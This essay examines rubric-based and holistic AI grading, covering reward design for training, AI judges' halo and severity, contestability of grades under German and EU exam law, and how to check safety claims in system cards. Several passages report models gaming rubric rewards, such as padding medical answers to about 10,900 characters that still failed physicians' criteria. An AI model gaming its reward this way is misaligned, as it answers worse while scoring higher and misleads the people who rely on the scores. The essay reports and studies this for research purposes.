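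### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

Better criteria may not be enough if the weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by keeping the criteria and changing how they were combined. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and graded the answers on coverage, which is the ordinary HealthBench score, and on appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

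| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose one group contains the dose, side effects and when to call a doctor, with a total weight of 8, and a second contains storage and missed doses, with a total weight of 4. An answer that gives the right dose and mentions side effects and when to call a doctor gets 8/12, while an answer that gives the wrong dose but mentions all four other topics gets 4/12. These scores depend on how the criteria are grouped, however. An answer that gives the right dose but mentions only storage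 and missed doses also gets 4/12, so it again ties with the wrong-dose answer.

The team could see the weakness of the weighted-sum reward before any training. Adding only the name of a relevant item to the original model's answers raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Consistent with this, the trained policy responded to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

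Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3, so neither length nor a poor choice of weights explains the drop. Asking the judge for one overall score instead of a weighted sum recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost. This counts in favour of holistic grading, since the judge had the same list both times and did better when it could decide how much each item mattered. But every version stayed far below the original model on appropriateness, so summing explains only part of the drop. The missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame could well account for some of the rest.

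The effect also depends on the subject. Weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. An AI judge did the scoring here too, although physicians wrote the medical criteria.

### Clearer wording and separate scores

When AI judges disagree about a rubric item, its wording may be the cause. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply the same rubrics, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and asked a language model to clarify them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench and a set of conversations, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

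A vague clause can be read in several ways, and rewriting it picks one. Han and Kim's procedure didn't use human ratings, so nothing in it favoured the reading the experts had in mind. Showing the editor some expert ratings might work better, but then the company would need the human labels it had hoped to do without.

Separate criteria are also less informative if the judge doesn't score them independently. Researchers in educational testing call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. If a judge marks memo A up on all five items because of a good overall impression, the five reasons Ruth sees all reflect that one impression.

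In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in AI judges' essay scores by removing the variation explained by the essays' overall quality and the judges' severity, then checking whether what remained of the sub-scores for different qualities still rose and fell together. When AI judges and people scored the same English essays, the AI judges showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on another, against 0.53 and 0.59. A first comparison had suggested that AI judges showed as much halo as trained human raters or more, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the figures change a great deal with the method of calculation.

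A simple way to reduce halo is to ask for each score in a separate call, which cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive models. Separate calls may matter less for specific yes-or-no items. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges normally check a whole rubric in one call, and checking each medical criterion separately changed the judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

AI judges can share a rubric and still differ in how strictly they grade. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored 977 essays from 0 to 1,000 on the same five official criteria, and the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient's. All 12 correlated about equally well with human scores. Whether a student passes could therefore depend on which model the school used, even with the same criteria.

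### Who chose the weights?

A critic of rubrics can object that they only move the unexplained judgement to an earlier stage, since somebody had to choose the criteria and weights, probably because they seemed right overall. Someone who asks why the dose has a weight of 4 and not 5 may get no better answer than Ruth gets when she asks why A scored 2.1.

A sample rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how much can depend on such choices. The question is about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the doctor should give only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose answer A recommends 150 and gives that reason. Answer B applies the formula, quotes the patient's test results, says that such severe acidosis needs careful treatment, and then recommends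 all 780 without mentioning the risk.

| Item | Weight in the rubric | Weight by label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains the partial dose | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps, then reduces the dose | 3 | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the severity | 2 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
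| Gives the full dose without a warning | −1 | 0.9 for avoiding this | Avoids it | Does it |

Under the rubric's own weights, A earns 5 + 4 = 9 points and B earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9, so the safe and unsafe answers tie. In the experiments that used a weighted sum, the researchers instead gave each item a fixed weight based on its label, such as "Essential" or "Optional". A then wins by 2.6 to 2.0. They chose labels partly because they were easier to implement, and don't explain why an "Important" item should count for 0.7. If the judge also credits B for showing its steps but overlooks the second half of that item, B wins under both systems, by 12 to 9 and by 2.7 to 2.6.

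Defenders of rubrics usually reply that a rubric's makers at least choose once, in public. The bicarbonate example supports this reply as well as the critic's objection. Anyone can find the fault by reading seven items and doing some addition, and a doctor can propose a correction that will apply to every later answer. With a reward model, Ruth might need hundreds of test cases to discover that it sometimes scores a dangerous dose above a safe one, and she still wouldn't know what to change.

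The exact weights may also matter less on average than they do in a close case like this one. When the researchers removed the importance labels, the trained model's HealthBench score barely changed, going from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Dawes similarly found that his formulas did well with equal weights as long as experts had picked the right factors. So the makers of a rubric mainly have to defend their choice of items, which is easier than defending the weights. For example, a doctor can explain why an answer should warn about correcting acidosis too fast, but probably not why the warning deserves 0.7 of a point.

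The reply is weaker for the rubrics that developers train on. Each prompt often gets its own rubric, and a language model usually chooses the criteria. The medical dataset in *Rubrics as Rewards* has about 155,000 model-written criteria for some 20,000 prompts. The checklist study covered 130,000 instructions, and a model gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100. Publishing such a dataset lets people inspect it, but nobody is likely to read most of it. The criteria are still reasons that someone could check, unlike the inside of a reward model. But until someone checks them, trusting them means trusting another model's unexplained judgement about what matters.

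### Using both kinds of grade

Developers can combine a rubric with a holistic grade, most simply by adding a broad item to the rubric. In early runs of the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist on whether the response addressed the request directly, without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone.

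Xia and colleagues combined rubric scores with those of an ordinary reward model to reward what the rubric misses without counting twice what it already covers. Their method uses the rubric scores to predict the reward model's score and counts only the difference. If the rubric scores predict 1.5 and the reward model gives 2.1, the extra 0.6 reflects something the rubric didn't capture. The method also rescales the difference and removes overlap among the rubric's categories. The table gives average results on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, from late in training.

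| Training reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Reward model only | 77.1 |
| Sum of the two | 78.1 |
| Rubric plus what it doesn't predict | 79.6 |

The holistic reward model alone did far better than the rubric alone, and adding the rubric to it gained at most 2.5 points. But Arena-Hard probably favours the reward model, because an AI judge compares whole answers, which resembles what the reward model learned to predict. Xia and colleagues tried combining the two only on chat, because no suitable reward models were readily available for science or medicine.

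Their analysis also shows that including a criterion in a rubric doesn't always make the model meet it. The model met fewer of the rubrics' conciseness items as its total score rose, because it could gain more points on other items by adding material. Grouping the criteria into five broad qualities, putting the scores for each on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the rubric-only result from 67.4 to 72.5. Averaging the five without the common scale lowered it to 64.8.

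Developers can instead keep a holistic grade out of training and use it to check the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in their comparison. This requires a trustworthy judge, which is hard to find in some subjects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared answers from before and after weighted-sum training without seeing any rubric. In medicine, both preferred the original model's answers. In science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the original in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. A team that used only one judge would have been confident that training had either harmed or improved the model's science answers, depending on which judge it chose.

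When holistic and rubric grades conflict, people therefore need to read some of the answers. If Ruth's colleagues prefer a short memo that scores lower on the rubric than a longer one, they may find that the longer memo's advice is hard to pick out from background the client didn't need. They can then add that fault to the rubric, which gives a reason for a preference they hadn't explained. Or they may find that the short memo leaves out a filing deadline and deserved its lower score.

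## When must a grade come with reasons?

If Ruth's company rejects the short memo because of its lower score, the junior lawyer who wrote it may ask why. Ruth could answer that the grader is right nine times in ten. That may justify her belief in the score, but it doesn't tell the lawyer what was wrong with the memo. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want reasons that justify it, not just an account of what caused it.

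### A good record and a single decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a system's reliability from the contestability of its decisions. Reliability concerns the system's record over many cases, and its developers and users have to demonstrate it. A decision is contestable if the person it affects has information they can use to demand a review or reversal. The burden of contesting the decision falls on that person, who usually isn't an expert.

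In one of their examples, a hospital's system predicts who is at risk of chronic fatigue and is right 95% of the time. It rates a man called Yaojun as high-risk because he is vegan. This makes sense as a general pattern, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can accept the 95% figure and still argue that his prediction is probably among the 5% that are wrong. He couldn't make that argument if the hospital had told him only the prediction and the system's accuracy.

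Huang and Grote ask only that the information show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, not that it prove the decision wrong. It is enough for the junior lawyer to learn that the memo lost points for leaving out the filing deadline, when the deadline is on page two.

Huang and Grote focus on a popular kind of explanation that describes what would have changed the outcome, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". Many such statements can be true of the same decision, and an institution can pick a harmless one. It might tell a rejected applicant that another year's experience would have been enough, when being white would also have been enough. Checking every combination of ten forbidden characteristics would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests. They therefore suggest letting people ask a limited number of what-if questions, with help from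 a caseworker.

This is easy with a grader, because the lawyer can edit the memo and have it scored again. However, people can also use repeated scoring to learn what raises the grade without improving the work, so a company would need to limit rescoring.

### Accuracy and acceptance

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that opacity is a defect even in an accurate system. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders use it rightfully. Even a correct decision looks arbitrary to people who can't tell why it went against them. Abiri relies on research that found people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they receive an explanation they can understand.

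This argument is about what people accept, and they can accept things they shouldn't. Abiri cites a study in which orderly legal form made Chinese respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. A fluent but false rationale might make a bad grade more acceptable in the same way. People also accept some decisions without any reasons, such as a coin toss before a football match. Abiri's argument gives institutions a practical motive to explain themselves, but it doesn't show that they owe anyone an explanation. A stronger reason to require one is that the junior lawyer may lose something because of the score, and has little protection against a mistake without knowing what the score was based on.

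Where explaining every output is impractical, Abiri would let institutions publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a second review. A defender of grades without reasons could go further and argue that a good track record and a right of appeal make reasons unnecessary.

Suppose an AI grader fails 2,000 exam candidates, 250 of whom should have passed. If every failed candidate can have a person mark the script from scratch, the university can correct most of those errors without explaining the first grade. But this takes a lot of marking, and seven in eight of the new marks will confirm the fail. Reasons would help candidates judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. If the university reviews only the scripts of candidates who can say what was wrong with the grading, it has to give reasons, because a candidate who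 has only a number has nothing specific to object to.

A second look can also be a mere formality. According to Abiri, it counts only if the provider can't choose which cases the reviewers hear, the reviewers are guaranteed access to the record, and their decisions can change outcomes. An examiner who just glances at the machine's grade and confirms it hasn't reviewed the script.

### What examiners owe a candidate

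*Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019), a judgment of Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG), shows how reasons and appeals depend on each other. A student interpreter failed the last permitted resit of an oral exam and asked for written reasons, which the examiners supplied. The student then objected that they had named three errors straight after the exam but many more in writing, had ignored the strengths of the performance, and had applied too high a standard. The university rejected the objections without first getting a response from all the examiners. A lower court accepted this, holding that the written reasons had already dealt with the objections.

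The Federal Administrative Court disagreed, because reasons and reconsideration have different purposes. Reasons allow a candidate to raise objections, and the examiners must then check their grade against those objections. The candidate has a right to the essential reasons, which must be clear on the decisive points but need not cover every detail. Once candidates have these reasons, they need only cast doubt on a particular judgement to require reconsideration, but a general complaint of harsh marking isn't enough. Only the examiners may decide whether the objections are sound. By then more than six years had passed and one examiner only partly remembered the exam, so the court ordered a new one.

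How much explanation is required, and when, varies. According to Nagl, German candidates have no right to margin notes justifying every point. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht 2019) held that an exam body may at first announce only the grade, provided that it gives reasons on appeal and the candidate can respond. The exam body can keep these reasons brief, explaining what answer the examiners expected and how the candidate's fell short.

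German law is stricter about appraisals of public employees. *BVerwG zur Begründung des Gesamturteils einer im Ankreuzverfahren erstellten dienstlichen Beurteilung* (2017), a summary by BDK, a German detectives' association, reports that a tick-box appraisal must normally include reasons for its overall verdict, and that the employer can't add them later in court. This matters for rubrics because a list of separate ratings doesn't by itself explain how someone combined them.

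A grader that gives only a verdict can't meet the German standard for exams, which requires the essential reasons that led the examiners to the grade, according to the Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG). A university could ask a language model to write a plausible defence of a reward model's score, but that defence wouldn't give the reasons behind the score. An AI judge can respond to an objection, though its stated reasons may also not be the ones that led to its grade. In any case, German law requires the examiner to read each script personally and evaluate it independently.

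EU data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it to make their own decision. Nagl concludes that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks making a solely automated decision. Nagl also recommends that examiners form their own view before seeing the model's grade, because graders tend to drift towards a grade they have already seen.

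The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, their providers must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. Universities that use these systems must put competent people in charge of them, with the authority to intervene, and tell candidates about the system. A candidate may demand an explanation of its part in the decision. Nagl thinks these duties probably apply even to a system that only proposes grades for an examiner to review.

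### Applying a standard or predicting a grade

Researchers usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of human grades. Nagl argues that in an exam it must also apply a stated standard to the answer and justify the result. The difference matters under German law because an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it departs from the model answer.

Suppose 98 of 100 candidates follow the model answer and two take a different but defensible route. A grader that grades the 98 correctly and fails the other two agrees with a fair examiner 98% of the time, but it has denied two people credit the law guarantees them. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders of legal answers give credit for such alternatives.

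Even a person may find it hard to score an answer that takes a new route. In one of Nagl's examples, question A is worth four points and question B six. B arises only if the answer to A is yes, so a candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches it. Marking out of ten limits that candidate to four points, while marking out of four allows full marks for less work. If nobody has taken that route before, the examiner can't rely on past grades and has to choose a rule and be able to defend it.

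Nagl compares eight ways of grading. The table gives his rating of whether each one provides reasons, with some of the evidence he reports.

| Method | Gives reasons? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a scheme | No | One grader's consistency was 0.58 in one study and 0.63 in another |
| Person with a rubric | At least partly | A marking scheme cut the spread of grades from 5.25 to 2.94 points |
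| Multiple choice and similar formats | No | GPT-4's help raised law students' results on these but not on essays |
| Similarity to a reference text | No | Correlated at most 0.21 with experts' scores for legal summaries |
| AI judge with a reference answer | At least partly | Passed a replacement test against three experts on Swiss exams |
| AI judge with general criteria | At least partly | Correlated near zero with human grades in one study that gave it no model solution |
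| AI judge with a rubric for the task | At least partly | Correlated 0.78 to 0.93 with professors' grades on four US exams, against 0.66 to 0.80 without the rubric |
| Comparing answers in pairs | No | Recovered the intended order of quality far better than rubric scores |

Nagl prefers rubrics written for the task, because people can separately check the standard, how the judge applied it and the final decision. But a grade that can be checked can still be wrong. In a Polish study, an AI judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

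The last row is awkward for Nagl's position. It comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with practising attorneys, in which comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. But the comparisons' advantage in accuracy was much smaller for individual judgements, where they favoured the answer intended to be better 67% of the time and rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The attorneys made about 50 comparisons per task, so many individual errors could cancel out. They gave about as many rubric scores, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the rubrics did worse. Still, with accuracy of 67%, a candidate who failed because of one comparison would have good cause to complain.

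Nagl replies that bare preferences can be used to rank scripts but don't explain why one failed, and that the resulting grade depends on who else took the exam. This is a good objection to giving candidates only a ranking, but not to comparison or holistic judgement in general. The BVerwG describes examiners as weighing a script's merits by standards drawn largely from personal experience, and comparing it with other candidates' work before choosing a grade. They may do this if they apply the same standards to everyone, give the essential reasons and reconsider when challenged. Nagl goes further by requiring criteria fixed in advance, but he presents this as good design, not a legal requirement. A university could use comparisons to rank scripts, then have an examiner explain why a particular script falls below the pass mark.

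### Safety claims that rest on AI grades

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that reports the tests behind their safety claims. AI judges may grade the test conversations when there are too many for people to read. These grades don't decide whether someone passes an exam, but the public and regulators may rely on the result.

Suppose a system card reports that an AI judge found harmful help in 10 of a model's 10,000 test conversations (0.1%). This is a claim about the model as a whole, so by Huang and Grote's distinction the developer has to show that the judge is reliable. 99% agreement with people would be almost no evidence of reliability, because harmful help is so rare that a judge that called every conversation safe could agree with them even more often.

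The errors that matter most are among the 9,990 conversations the judge passed. Suppose people read a random 100 of them and find nothing harmful. If 3% of the passed conversations were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The check therefore can't confidently rule out 300 missed cases, which is 30 times the published number. To lower that limit from 3% to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 passed conversations without finding a harmful one.

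To challenge the claim, an outsider would need to know how the developer defined harmful help, which judge and prompt it used, and how it chose the test conversations. The outsider would also need to know how many of the conversations the judge passed were read by people, and what those readers found. Those conversations should come from the new model, and the developer should say whether it trained that model on grades from this judge or a similar one.

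This information would expose gaps in the argument, but showing that the claim is false requires transcripts or access to the model. Developers have good reasons not to publish every transcript, since some could contain dangerous instructions. Independent evaluators could read them on the public's behalf, as in the division of labour that Huang and Grote describe, where experts test a system and the public receives an assurance that they have done so properly. Abiri's conditions for a second look apply too. If the developer picks the transcripts or can suppress the findings, the evaluators' approval gives the public little reason to trust the claim.

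### When a bare grade is enough

Müller observes that people demand more justification as the stakes rise. If Ruth has a grader rank ten drafts of her email, she doesn't need reasons for the ranking, because she can read the top draft before sending it and choose another if she dislikes it. The grader only has to save her time, and a bad ranking leaves nobody else worse off.

Ruth's position changes if she uses the same grader to rank job applicants' writing samples. She may still save time, but its mistakes harm the applicants, and a rejected applicant can't correct one by reading the other samples. If the company rejects people because of those scores, it should be able to tell them what counted against their work and have a person review it when they object.
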